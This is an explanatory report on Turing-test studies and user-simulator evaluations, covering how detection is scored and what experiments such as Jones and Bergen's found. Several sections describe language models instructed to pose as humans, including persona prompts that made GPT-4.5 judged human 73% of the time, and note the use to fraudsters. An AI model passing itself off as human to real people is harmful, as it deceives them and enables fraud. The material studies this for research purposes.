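# How well people distinguish synthetic dialogues from real ones

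## What is a judge asked to decide, and how is the answer scored?

A synthetic dialogue is a conversation in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) has written a part that a person might have written. To find out how well people distinguish these dialogues from real ones, researchers show judges both kinds and ask them to decide which is which. The results matter to people who study fraud and manipulation, who fear that a machine can pass for a person online. They also matter to developers of AI assistants, who often want a machine that can pass for a person, because a program that plays the human user (a user simulator) lets them test or train an assistant without recruiting thousands of volunteers.

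The experiments derive from the "imitation game" in Turing (1950), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to identify the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. His baseline was therefore the error rate in the man–woman game, whereas later studies mostly use the 50% expected from guessing. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questions. Some later writers mistook this prediction for a pass mark. In a 1952 radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing instead proposed a jury that would judge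 many times, with a real man sometimes in the machine's place. Without real men, a jury could answer "machine" every time and always be right.

### Three questions that sound the same

"Is this a human?" covers at least three tasks, and a result from one of them may not carry over to the others.

Someone may want to know whether their own chat partner is human. Harel and Marron (2023), in *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, treat this as an everyday question, one that might come up while messaging a service centre, and distinct from forensic questions about who made a finished text or picture. In an experiment, this person is the interrogator and the hidden partner is the witness. The interrogator chooses what to talk about and, if an answer seems odd, can press on it, change the subject or set a trap.

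A person who reads a conversation between two strangers can do none of this. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) calls such a reader a "displaced" judge. This judge sees only what the witness wrote to somebody else, not how long the witness took to write it. That is a worse position to judge from but probably a more common one, since many online exchanges have more readers than participants.

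In studies of user simulators, the judge knows that one party is an AI assistant and has to decide whether the *user* is real. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of a trained user simulator, annotators read two dialogues built on the same user profile and had to pick the one that a real user had produced. *SWE-Together* (2026) set the same kind of task with records of programming sessions, in which a real or simulated user directs a coding agent.

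The humans in the comparison also have different goals. In a Turing test, the human witness knows about the test and tries to seem human. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a bonus for both the interrogator and the human witness if the interrogator got the answer right. A real user of a coding agent wants a bug fixed and has no reason to prove to a future reader that they are human. A chatbot with a charming invented personality might do well for five minutes with an interrogator but seem implausible as a programmer asking for help with a failing test.

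Small changes in wording alter what the judge decides, even within one task. In *clem:todd* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems that help users complete tasks, annotators chose which of two dialogues was more *natural*. A judge could be fairly sure that the tidier dialogue came from a machine and still find it more natural. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), 360 paid participants saw a particular user's history and two candidate replies, and chose the reply that this user had written. This is a harder test for the simulator than seeming human, because the reply must also fit that user.

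### What each design allows one to conclude

The simplest design is the single judgment, in which a judge considers one witness or transcript at a time and answers "human" or "AI". Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used this design for five-minute live conversations. Participants called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time, and real people 67% of the time. They called real people human 13 points more often than GPT-4, a gap that would be missed by comparing the 54% only with the 50% expected from guessing. A single-judgment study therefore needs both the share of AIs called human and the share of humans called human.

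In a forced choice, the judge sees one real and one synthetic item and must pick the real one. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and a general tendency to trust or suspect people doesn't matter, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is human. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person, whereas a judge who sees only one item must rely on their idea of how people write. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give both points as reasons why their three-party test, with two witnesses at once, should be harder for a machine than their earlier test.

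In a forced choice, a judge may still favour whichever item comes first, so researchers shuffle the order. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark for user simulators that uses a language model as the judge (a machine judge), runs every comparison twice, with the two conversations swapped. Forced choice is also a limited guide to ordinary life, because it measures whether people can tell two dialogues apart when they see them side by side and know that one is fake. Somebody chatting online has only one partner, with no warning that the partner may be fake and no second conversation for comparison.

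Georgeson warns in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of lecture notes on measuring perception, that researchers quite often mistake a single-item experiment for a forced choice because the observer has to give one of two answers. An interrogator who must answer "human" or "AI" about one witness is taking part in a single-item experiment.

Some studies let judges decline to decide. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), which tests AI agents that work together with people, annotators compared two records of the same task and said which one had a simulated user, or that they could not tell. For pairs with one real and one simulated user, 26% of the answers were "indistinguishable". When annotators did choose, they were right 56.9% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. This figure is not directly comparable to accuracy on a forced choice, because it leaves out the cases annotators found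 hardest. If they had guessed at random on those, their overall accuracy would have been about 55%.

The 26% also needs a baseline, which the study sensibly provided by including two real users in half of the pairs. If judges answer "indistinguishable" about equally often for these pairs and for mixed pairs, the answer is evidence of similarity, but if they give it far more often for two real users, they are noticing something in the mixed pairs. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), where people judged their teammates, also offered "not sure" as an answer and reported those answers separately rather than counting them in either category. This is a fair way to treat them, but the measure of discrimination then covers only the teammates participants were willing to classify.

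In a realism rating, the judge scores how human or natural a dialogue seems, often from 1 to 5. Ratings are cheap to collect and can show where a simulator has improved. But unless judges also rate real dialogues, the ratings can't show that people are unable to tell the simulator's dialogues from real ones. Suppose synthetic dialogues average 4.3 out of 5. Real dialogues might also average 4.3, or they might average 3.1 because real users mistype, wander off topic and forget what they asked for. In the second case, anyone could tell the two apart by treating the polished conversations as fake.

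In *clem:todd*, human evaluators saw generated dialogues next to real ones for the same task, while a language model scored each generated dialogue alone. The paper describes these as fundamentally different methods, and they can give different results. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports both style ratings and a discrimination test on the SimulatorArena benchmark. General-purpose frontier models were rated higher for explicit similarity of style, but the judge found the specially trained MIMESIS simulator harder to distinguish from real users.

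Ratings are far more informative when judges also rate real dialogues. In the method explained by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, every rating above 1 is first counted as a "yes", and the rate of "yes" ratings is calculated separately for real and synthetic dialogues. The same is then done for ratings above 2, above 3 and above 4, so a five-point scale gives four pairs of rates. Plotting one rate against the other traces a curve, and the area under it estimates how often the judge would have been right in a forced choice. This area can miss a difference in how widely the ratings vary. If real dialogues get ratings spread between 1 and 5 while synthetic ones all get a 3, the area may be exactly one half, even though anyone who looked at the whole batch could identify the synthetic dialogues by their sameness.

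### Accuracy, pass rate and win rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. When judges assess one item at a time, the pass rate is the share of items of one kind that they call human, so the AI and real people each have a pass rate. In forced choice, the win rate is the share of pairs in which judges pick the synthetic item as the real one. Judges must pick one item in each pair, so the win rate is 100% minus their accuracy.

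Studies use different names for their measures, and some report the judges' accuracy while others report the simulator's win rate. A low score is good for the simulator only if it measures accuracy. *SWE-Together* reports a "Turing pass rate" of 46%, which this report calls a win rate, so its annotators were right 54% of the time. *TRACER* reports an accuracy of 49.5% for its best simulator, which means a win rate of 50.5%.

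When a study contains equal numbers of humans and AIs, accuracy in single judgments equals 50% plus half the gap between the two pass rates. A judge who calls nearly everyone human can therefore have the same accuracy as one who calls nearly everyone an AI.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a judge's sensitivity from their response bias. In the version that fits this subject, every witness leaves the judge with some impression of humanness. These impressions vary, forming one bell curve for real people and another, overlapping curve for machines. The judge sets a threshold and calls every witness above it human. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. Response bias is the position of the threshold. A trusting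 judge has a low threshold, and so calls more people and more machines human.

Sensitivity follows from the two pass rates:

d′ = z(share of humans called human) − z(share of AIs called human)

Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge does not distinguish the two kinds of dialogue at all. The usual measure of response bias, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. With the formula above, a negative c means the judge leans towards "human" and a positive c means the judge leans towards "AI".

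Two hypothetical judges assess the same chatbot and the same people. Judge A calls the people human 80% of the time and the chatbot human 60% of the time. For Judge B, the rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans called human | 80% | 50% |
| AIs called human (the AI's pass rate) | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy, with equal numbers of each | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 0.52 |
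| Response bias, c | −0.55 | 0.26 |
| AI's expected win rate in a forced choice | 34% | 36% |

For judge A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, a difference of 0.59. For judge B, z(50%) is 0 and z(30%) is −0.52, a difference of 0.52. The two are about equally good at telling people from machines. But a study with judges like A would report that the chatbot fooled people 60% of the time, while a study with judges like B would report 30% for the same chatbot, because judges like A are more willing to answer "human".

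Accuracy also depends on the mix of witnesses. If nine out of ten witnesses were human, judge A would be right 76% of the time and judge B 52%, with no change in the skill of either. The two pass rates, and therefore d′, would stay the same as long as the judges didn't change their thresholds.

Accuracy and d′ nearly agree in this example, but they differ more when the bias is strong. Georgeson compares imaginary doctors, who correctly classify 80% of X-rays with tumours and 80% of those without, with an imaginary machine that correctly classifies 98% and 62%. Both are right 80% of the time, yet d′ is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine. The machine is better at distinguishing the two kinds of X-ray, but it loses accuracy by answering "tumour" too often.

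For a forced choice the formula is

d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

The √2 arises because the judge in a forced choice compares two noisy impressions. The gap between them is d′ on average, and its standard deviation is √2 times that of either impression alone. The judge is right whenever the gap falls on the correct side of zero, so z(accuracy) equals d′ divided by √2. This formula gives the last row of the table, where pass rates of 60% and 30% turn into nearly equal win rates. It also means that the same accuracy reflects different degrees of skill in different designs. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d′ of 0.51 for an unbiased judge in single judgments and 0.36 in a forced choice, because seeing both items makes the task easier.

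Applying the same arithmetic to the two-party test by Jones and Bergen, pass rates of 67% for people and 54% for GPT-4 give a d′ of about 0.34, so interrogators would be expected to pick the real person about 59% of the time in a forced choice. For ELIZA, d′ is 1.21 and the expected rate is about 80%. These estimates are rough because they pool many interrogators whose thresholds surely differed, but they suggest that GPT-4 was hard but not impossible to recognise in that test.

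Which answer counts as the "signal" is a convention. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) scores a correctly identified AI as a hit, which is the reverse of the formula above. This leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. The study's first analysis of which interrogators did well used raw accuracy, and a second analysis using d′ did not meaningfully change the results. The correction therefore does not always matter, but researchers have to make it to find out whether it does.

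Stanislaw and Todorov stress that d′ is free of response bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which researchers cannot check from yes-or-no answers. If people vary more than machines do in how human they seem, which is plausible, the curves are not equally wide. Another problem is that a judge who catches every AI has an AI pass rate of 0%, and z(0%) is minus infinity. Researchers commonly add half a case to the counts before computing the rates, which keeps d′ finite but makes it unreliable for someone who has judged only a few witnesses.

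Researchers can test the theory by deliberately shifting the judge's threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) told language models judging German texts that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, and also swapped the order of the answer options. Both changes should shift the bias but not the sensitivity. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports the two measures separately for human and AI interrogators, and found that GPT-4 was a less sensitive interrogator than people were.

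### When judges do worse than a coin

Judges who are right only 30% of the time in a forced choice, over many pairs, must be responding to a real difference between the two kinds of dialogue but taking it as a sign of the wrong kind. If they could perceive no difference, they would be right about half the time. If they reversed all their verdicts, they would be right 70% of the time. In the formula, 30% accuracy gives a d′ of −0.74 and 70% gives +0.74, which is the same distance from zero with the opposite sign.

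Stanislaw and Todorov mention two explanations for scores below chance: sampling error, and observers who mix up the response buttons. A large enough sample addresses the first, and the second seems unlikely when the buttons are labelled "human" and "AI". A more interesting possibility in these experiments is that people have a mistaken idea of how humans write, and the machine matches it better than actual humans do. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, displaced judges called the most successful GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time and real people human only 58.2% of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.57.

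The same judges were right about that GPT-4 witness only 22% of the time, but this figure is just 100% minus its pass rate. Any judge inclined to answer "human" will score badly on AIs alone, even one who can tell AIs from humans better than chance. Judge A in the table, for example, is right about only 40% of AIs but has a positive d′. In single judgments, a reversal shows up as an AI pass rate higher than the human one.

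Whether a reversal counts as success depends on what the machine is for. If the worry is deception, a win rate of 70% is worse than one of 50%. For a user simulator, a win rate of 70% is about as large a defect as one of 30%, because in both cases people can detect a difference between simulated and real users. *SimulatorArena* treats 50% as the ideal and a significant departure in either direction as a sign of noticeable differences. *MIMESIS* publishes only the distance from 50%, so its best simulator's score of 38.7 could mean that the judge was right 88.7% of the time or 11.3% of the time.

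## Can people tell a machine from a person while talking to it?

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looked for patterns in each message and answered from templates, like a psychotherapist. Users credited even this program with human qualities, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. It has complicated live tests ever since, because a machine can do well either because it imitates people skilfully or because its judges are credulous.

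The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from the early 1990s until around 2020, tested chatbots on human judges. Its founders offered $100,000 for a program that fooled all four judges, but no program won it (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, *Human or Not?*, 2023). The organisers also gave smaller prizes each year, and entrants learned tricks for winning them. *The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2017) lists some of these tricks. Programs changed the subject when a question was hard, posed as non-native speakers so that judges would forgive mistakes, or acted whimsically so that abrupt jumps in the conversation seemed in character.

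A chatbot called Eugene Goostman combined several of these tricks at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced about a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, using a pass mark of 30% that they took from Turing's prediction about the year 2000. Walsh reprints a transcript in which the judge decided that Eugene was human even though it avoided some of her questions. When she asked whether its guinea pig was male or female, Eugene told her to ask the guinea pig, and when she asked about the weather, it called such talk a waste of time.

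Walsh thought a 30% pass mark was too low and a five-minute conversation too short. He argued that when interrogators talk to a human and a machine together, the machine should pass only if they pick it as the human half the time. Language models have since met that standard in some experiments and fallen far short of it in others.

### Conversations with one partner

The largest live test, and one of the least controlled, was "Human or Not?", an online game released in 2023 by the Israeli AI company AI21 Labs. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month and held over 10 million conversations. Players took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so most conversations had four or five messages from each side.

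AI21 Labs ran its bots on several language models, including GPT-4, and prompted each bot to play a particular human character. One was Maria, a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was bad at maths and never used capital letters. The bots could also draw on local news and weather, paused to imitate typing, and sometimes left a conversation as if offended.

Jannai and colleagues report that players were right 60% of the time when their partner was a bot and 73% of the time when it was a person. The bots therefore passed as human 40% of the time, and the players' sensitivity (d′) was about 0.87. In a forced choice between a bot and a person, players with that sensitivity would pick the person about 73% of the time, so they told the two apart fairly well given how little information they had.

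Both players in the game were guessing, rather than one acting as interrogator and the other as witness, so a player might spend much of the two minutes trying to prove they were human. Many people also pretended to be bots for fun, which lowered the human pass rate and made players look worse at the task than they were. AI21 Labs included no obviously weak machine for comparison, so it is hard to know how many wrong answers came from people who weren't really trying.

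Jones and Bergen's own public test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, addressed some of these problems. It separated the two roles, allowed five minutes per game and added ELIZA as a baseline. After exclusions, 4,730 games remained, 793 of them with human witnesses. The most important result was that GPT-4's pass rate varied from 6% with the worst prompt to 50% with the best, although the 6% is based on only 18 games because the software kept choosing the witnesses that did well. Human witnesses passed 66% of the time.

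The best prompt told GPT-4 to be young and sassy, type mostly in lowercase, say little and readily admit to not knowing things. In small experiments within the study, instructions to make more spelling and grammar mistakes generally raised the pass rate. Jones and Bergen also tried one of AI21 Labs' published prompts with GPT-4, and interrogators judged it human in only 21% of its 43 games. The 40% from "Human or Not?" is an average over many bots, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference gives some reason to think that the two-minute limit made bots easier to mistake for people.

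For the controlled version of the two-party test, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played once, either as a human witness or as an interrogator of one kind of witness. GPT-4 had a pass rate of 54% and people 67%. The range of plausible values for GPT-4 ran from 44% to 63%, so the study didn't establish that interrogators did better than chance on GPT-4. But they called real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so the title's claim that people "cannot distinguish" the two is too strong.

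GPT-3.5, an older model, reached 50% in that experiment, up from 20% with its best prompt in the public test. ELIZA scored 22% in both. The reason for GPT-3.5's increase is unclear, because Jones and Bergen had changed the participants and adapted the prompt, and may have used a newer version of the model. The increase suggests that a pass rate is not a fixed property of a model.

### Two witnesses at once

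The best evidence comes from the three-party test, which Jones and Bergen first reported in a 2025 preprint. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer replication. Jones and Bergen ran the main experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then with 158 Prolific workers to see whether the results would hold in a different population.

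Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. The interrogator saw a split screen with two chats, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Everyone could send only one message at a time, and the software delayed each machine reply based on its length and the length of the previous message. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were and why. The analysis covered 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

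The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen gave all three language models a basic prompt, telling them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included the participants' instructions and some recent news. In the persona condition, the researchers also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona and these two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The researchers then collected new games to test the winners, so the selection doesn't inflate the main results.

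The table gives the win rates. The d′ values come from the formula for forced choice and the overall win rates.

| AI witness | Games | Win rate, all | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 254 | 73% | 69% | 76% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 247 | 56% | 45% | 65% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 123 | 38% | 26% | 47% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 141 | 36% | 28% | 42% | 0.51 |
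| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 18% | 27% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 125 | 21% | 17% | 25% | 1.14 |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of the time, so interrogators were right 27% of the time. z(27%) is −0.61, and multiplying by √2 gives −0.87. This is almost as far from zero as ELIZA's 1.04, but negative. Interrogators therefore noticed a fairly large difference between GPT-4.5 and people, but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

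The experiment included ELIZA to show that interrogators could tell at least one machine from a person. If they had all guessed at random, every machine would have had a win rate of about 50%, which could have been mistaken for passing the test. In both populations, interrogators picked the human over ELIZA significantly more often than chance, so they could recognise at least one machine with the same interface and five-minute limit used for the others.

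However, this check shows only that the experiment could reveal a difference as large as the one between ELIZA and a person, not a small one. Among undergraduates, LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games. That isn't significantly below half, but it is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so undergraduates may have been able to spot LLaMa quite often. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't have this weakness, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, which a shortage of data can't explain.

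LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% is a poor summary because it combines 45% among undergraduates with 65% among Prolific workers. Only the Prolific workers picked LLaMa as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Every machine in the table had a higher win rate with Prolific workers than with undergraduates, so the win rate depends on the judges as well as the machine.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate of being judged human fell by 37 percentage points. It then did not do significantly better in either population than Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program about sixty years older. GPT-4o also did about as well as ELIZA, but when it played a persona in a later two-party test, interrogators judged it human 77% of the time. Personas probably make such a difference because people now know how AI assistants usually write, and a model without a persona defaults to that style.

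### More time, and the studies with detection above 90%

Five minutes gives an interrogator little time to get to know someone, particularly when it is split between two conversations. Walsh suggested conversations of 30 minutes, or letting interrogators continue until they felt certain. Within the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found that longer games ended in correct verdicts slightly more often, but the effect was not significant. It was significant for LLaMa alone, which gave some support to the idea that more time would help.

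They then ran a replication with 205 new Prolific workers and 396 games, all of which lasted the full 15 minutes. The median number of messages per conversation rose to 22. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and the two language models again played a persona. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports win rates of 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA.

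Tripling the time to fifteen minutes did not make the language models easy to identify, though it may have helped a little. LLaMa and ELIZA both did worse than they had in the five-minute games with Prolific workers, where LLaMa won 65% and ELIZA 27%, but the participants were different people and the samples were modest. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% could come from the extra ten minutes or from the change of model, and the experiment can't separate the two. If each of the three machines played about a third of the games, the figure for GPT-5 is also uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

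Two other three-party studies reached the opposite result with older models. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Restrepo Echavarria, 2025), interrogators talked to ChatGPT-4 and a person over WhatsApp in sessions of about seven minutes, and they identified the machine in nine sessions out of ten. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so the interrogators probably had some real ability to recognise ChatGPT-4, but ten sessions are too few to show how much. The interrogators said they recognised the machine because it seemed intellectually more capable than an individual human.

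In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, a critique of Restrepo Echavarria's paper with the same main title, Giunti (2025) argues that the paper's rigid criteria and limited data don't fully justify its conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails. A machine that fails because it shows too much knowledge could do better by hiding some of its ability, and a persona prompt is an instruction to do that.

In *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), Temtsin and colleagues aimed to follow Turing's instructions more closely than earlier experiments had. They tested GPT-4 Turbo in conversations without a time limit. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports that interrogators identified it as the machine 97% of the time, and attributes this to the unlimited time, which gave them more evidence.

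Time may be part of the explanation, but the models also differed. Restrepo Echavarria and Temtsin's group both tested versions of GPT-4, and in Jones and Bergen's experiment participants identified GPT-4o without a persona as a machine in 79% of games after no more than five minutes. A detection rate above 90% for a model of that generation is therefore not far from Jones and Bergen's result. The larger conflict is between 97% for GPT-4 Turbo with unlimited time and 41% for GPT-5 with a persona and 15 minutes. None of these studies tested the same model with the same prompt under both procedures, so how much each factor contributed remains unknown.

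### Interrogators with little at stake

Jones and Bergen's undergraduates and Prolific workers had no special training and earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* makes this one of its main criticisms. It also objects that participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, which may have confused them, and that nobody quizzed them on the instructions. As further evidence of a problem, it notes that about a quarter of interrogators took ELIZA for the human.

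That last figure does suggest some inattention. But inattention pulls every win rate towards 50%, since a person who guesses at random picks the machine half the time. If attentive interrogators always recognized ELIZA as the machine, its 23% win rate would mean that 46% of all verdicts were guesses. If the same share of verdicts on GPT-4.5 with the persona were guesses, attentive interrogators must have chosen it over the real person about 93% of the time to produce its 73% win rate. The true share of guesses is probably much lower, because some attentive people surely mistook ELIZA for a person. Careless interrogators can only have made GPT-4.5's result look less extreme. They are a more serious problem when a win rate is slightly below 50%, because they may hide a real ability to detect the machine.

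*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* describes a test designed to fix perceived flaws in earlier ones. In the "simple" version, people chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In the "enhanced" version, they chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. Each participant had a single role and had to pass a quiz about it. A correct verdict earned each of the two humans a 50-cent bonus, which doubled their pay.

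Without a persona prompt, accuracy was 68% in the simple test and 93% in the enhanced one. With a prompt that asked for typos, hesitation and personal anecdotes, accuracy was 44% in the simple test and 71% in the enhanced one. People seem able to detect even a machine with a persona if the test gives them a good chance and a reason to try.

Two things weaken that conclusion. All the games used Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas the LLaMa in Jones and Bergen's study has 405 billion. The samples were also small. The 71% comes from 31 games, and the true figure could lie between 53% and 84%.

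Third, the simple test contained no human partners, so an accuracy of 44% means only that participants called the machine human 56% of the time. The study didn't measure how often they would have called real people human, but if the rate were 80%, their d′ would be 0.69 and their expected accuracy in a forced choice 69%. The rise from 44% to 71% could therefore come almost entirely from the change of format, rather than from the bonus, the quiz or the extra three minutes.

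The paper also claims that a machine should never outperform people in a Turing test, and that a human score below 50% is a sign of a badly run experiment. That doesn't follow, because a well-run experiment can also produce such a score if its interrogators are wrong about how people write.

The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In the public test, accuracy rose with the number of games people had played, and those who reported knowing more about language models did better. The 500-person experiment showed no benefit from such knowledge. In the three-party test, neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy across the two populations. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* interprets the results as showing that interrogators got worse over the rounds. It suggests that someone who has just recognised one machine may look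 for the same signs in the next, which is a different model.

People who say they know about language models don't necessarily have practice in detecting them. Dolan lists computer scientists and specially trained interrogators among the groups that future research might test. Until someone tests such groups, the results describe ordinary people, who are also the people a fraudster would try to fool.

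### A character built to deceive

Like Eugene Goostman, the persona in the three-party test gave the machine an excuse for limited answers. A shy young person who writes in slang can be expected to keep answers short. The prompt in the two-party test had also told GPT-4 not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths. Walsh wanted to rule out such excuses by requiring every participant to be, or to imitate, a college-educated adult.

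The resemblance is only partial, because Eugene needed an excuse for being unable to hold a conversation, whereas GPT-4.5 could hold one and mainly needed to sound less like an assistant. A shy young person who spends a lot of time online is also much more common than a Ukrainian child with a guinea pig, especially on a university campus. Still, the objection limits what we can conclude from the 73%, which is the win rate of one model in one role, in a short chat between strangers. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 would pass as a nurse in conversation with other nurses, or as somebody's brother.

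The game has always required the machine to deceive, though some critics object to instructing it to do so. Without that instruction, a machine could admit to being one when asked, and the test would measure its honesty. The basic prompt also told the models to convince the interrogator that they were human, yet GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games with it. The persona prompt added information about how to do this.

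People supplied the knowledge of how to appear human when they wrote the persona prompt. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. The 36% figure is therefore the better measure of what a model does unaided. The 73% figure is more relevant to fraud, because a fraudster can write a persona prompt in a few minutes and would choose whichever character worked best.

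Jones and Bergen argued in the two-party study that their results probably understate the risk of deception in daily life, where people aren't watching for machines. This seems right for a first exchange with a stranger, but in a longer relationship people can also phone, meet or ask a mutual friend, which none of these experiments allowed.

### Human witnesses who don't seem human

In a forced choice, the machine can win because the human witness is unconvincing. Jones and Bergen asked witnesses to convince the interrogator that they were human but paid them nothing extra for succeeding. A bored student who gives minimal answers is easy to beat. Even witnesses who mean well can fail. In the two-party test, one interrogator was completely certain that a real person was an AI because the replies were slow and the person wouldn't name the place where they grew up.

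*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* sensibly tried to motivate human witnesses by offering them a bonus for proving they were human. The bonus's own effect is unknown because the enhanced test introduced it together with many other changes. Paid witnesses may also behave quite unlike the people one normally meets online, who rarely make such an effort to help a stranger tell whether they are real. Tests with motivated witnesses measure how well judges can tell people from machines when the witnesses help, while tests with indifferent witnesses are closer to ordinary chat.

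UC San Diego suggests that the undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers because they had more in common, such as experiences and details of campus life, and could use these to probe one another. The basic prompt already included some of this information by listing the current psychology courses. However, Jones and Bergen found that undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies examined, not only with questions about shared surroundings. Interrogators and human witnesses came from the same population, so the students may have been better interrogators, easier to recognise as human, or both.

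## Can people tell from reading someone else's conversation?

A displaced judge, who only reads the chat, can't choose the questions and usually can't see how long each reply took. Such a judge also has less at stake than the interrogator, whom the witness is trying to fool, and may be reading dozens of transcripts in one afternoon.

Readers have some advantages over the people asking the questions. They can reread earlier lines, and they don't have to think of the next question while weighing the last answer, so it isn't obvious without an experiment that they should do worse.

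### Psychiatrists and PARRY

An early experiment used PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built to imitate a paranoid patient. PARRY searched the interviewer's sentences for words and phrases that might show whether the interviewer meant well. An insult raised its anger score, a threat raised its fear score, and its mistrust score rose with both. The program then chose a prewritten reply based on those scores and the topic. If it recognised nothing in a sentence, it replied with a request for clarification, another remark on the same topic or a new topic.

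Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospitalised paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that either might be a program. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) explained in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* that interviewers who know about a program tend to ask questions designed to expose it. Not telling the psychiatrists made the interviews more natural, but it also meant that nobody asked such questions, which might have helped later readers identify the program.

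It also led the interviewers to explain away PARRY's mistakes. One psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?" and PARRY answered "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense. The psychiatrist remarked that the question hadn't worked too well. After another irrelevant answer, the psychiatrist thought the patient might have become too defensive to reply directly.

Colby's group then sent the transcripts to other psychiatrists. In the 1971 study, 33 of them rated how paranoid the patients seemed, again without knowing about the program. In a follow-up study, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) told readers that one of two interviews was with a program and asked which. They wrote to 100 psychiatrists, and 21 of the 41 who replied were right (51%). They also wrote to 100 computer scientists, who might know better how programs fail, and 32 of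 the 67 who replied were right (48%). Later writers sometimes merge the two studies and report that the 33 psychiatrists spotted the machine 48% of the time, although those psychiatrists were never asked to identify it.

Both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing. But with only 41 replies, the true rate for psychiatrists could be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. The interviews also involved only four patients, one of whom took part four times, so the results depended a lot on how those few people talked.

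A second experiment casts more doubt on the result than the small sample does. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought*, made a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. They paired its interviews with patient interviews and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) chose correctly. Later Turing tests used ELIZA to check that judges could recognise at least one poor machine. The random version of PARRY provided a similar check here, and the psychiatrists could not reliably identify it. If readers can't identify a program that replies at random, their failure to identify the ordinary PARRY is weak evidence that it simulated a patient well.

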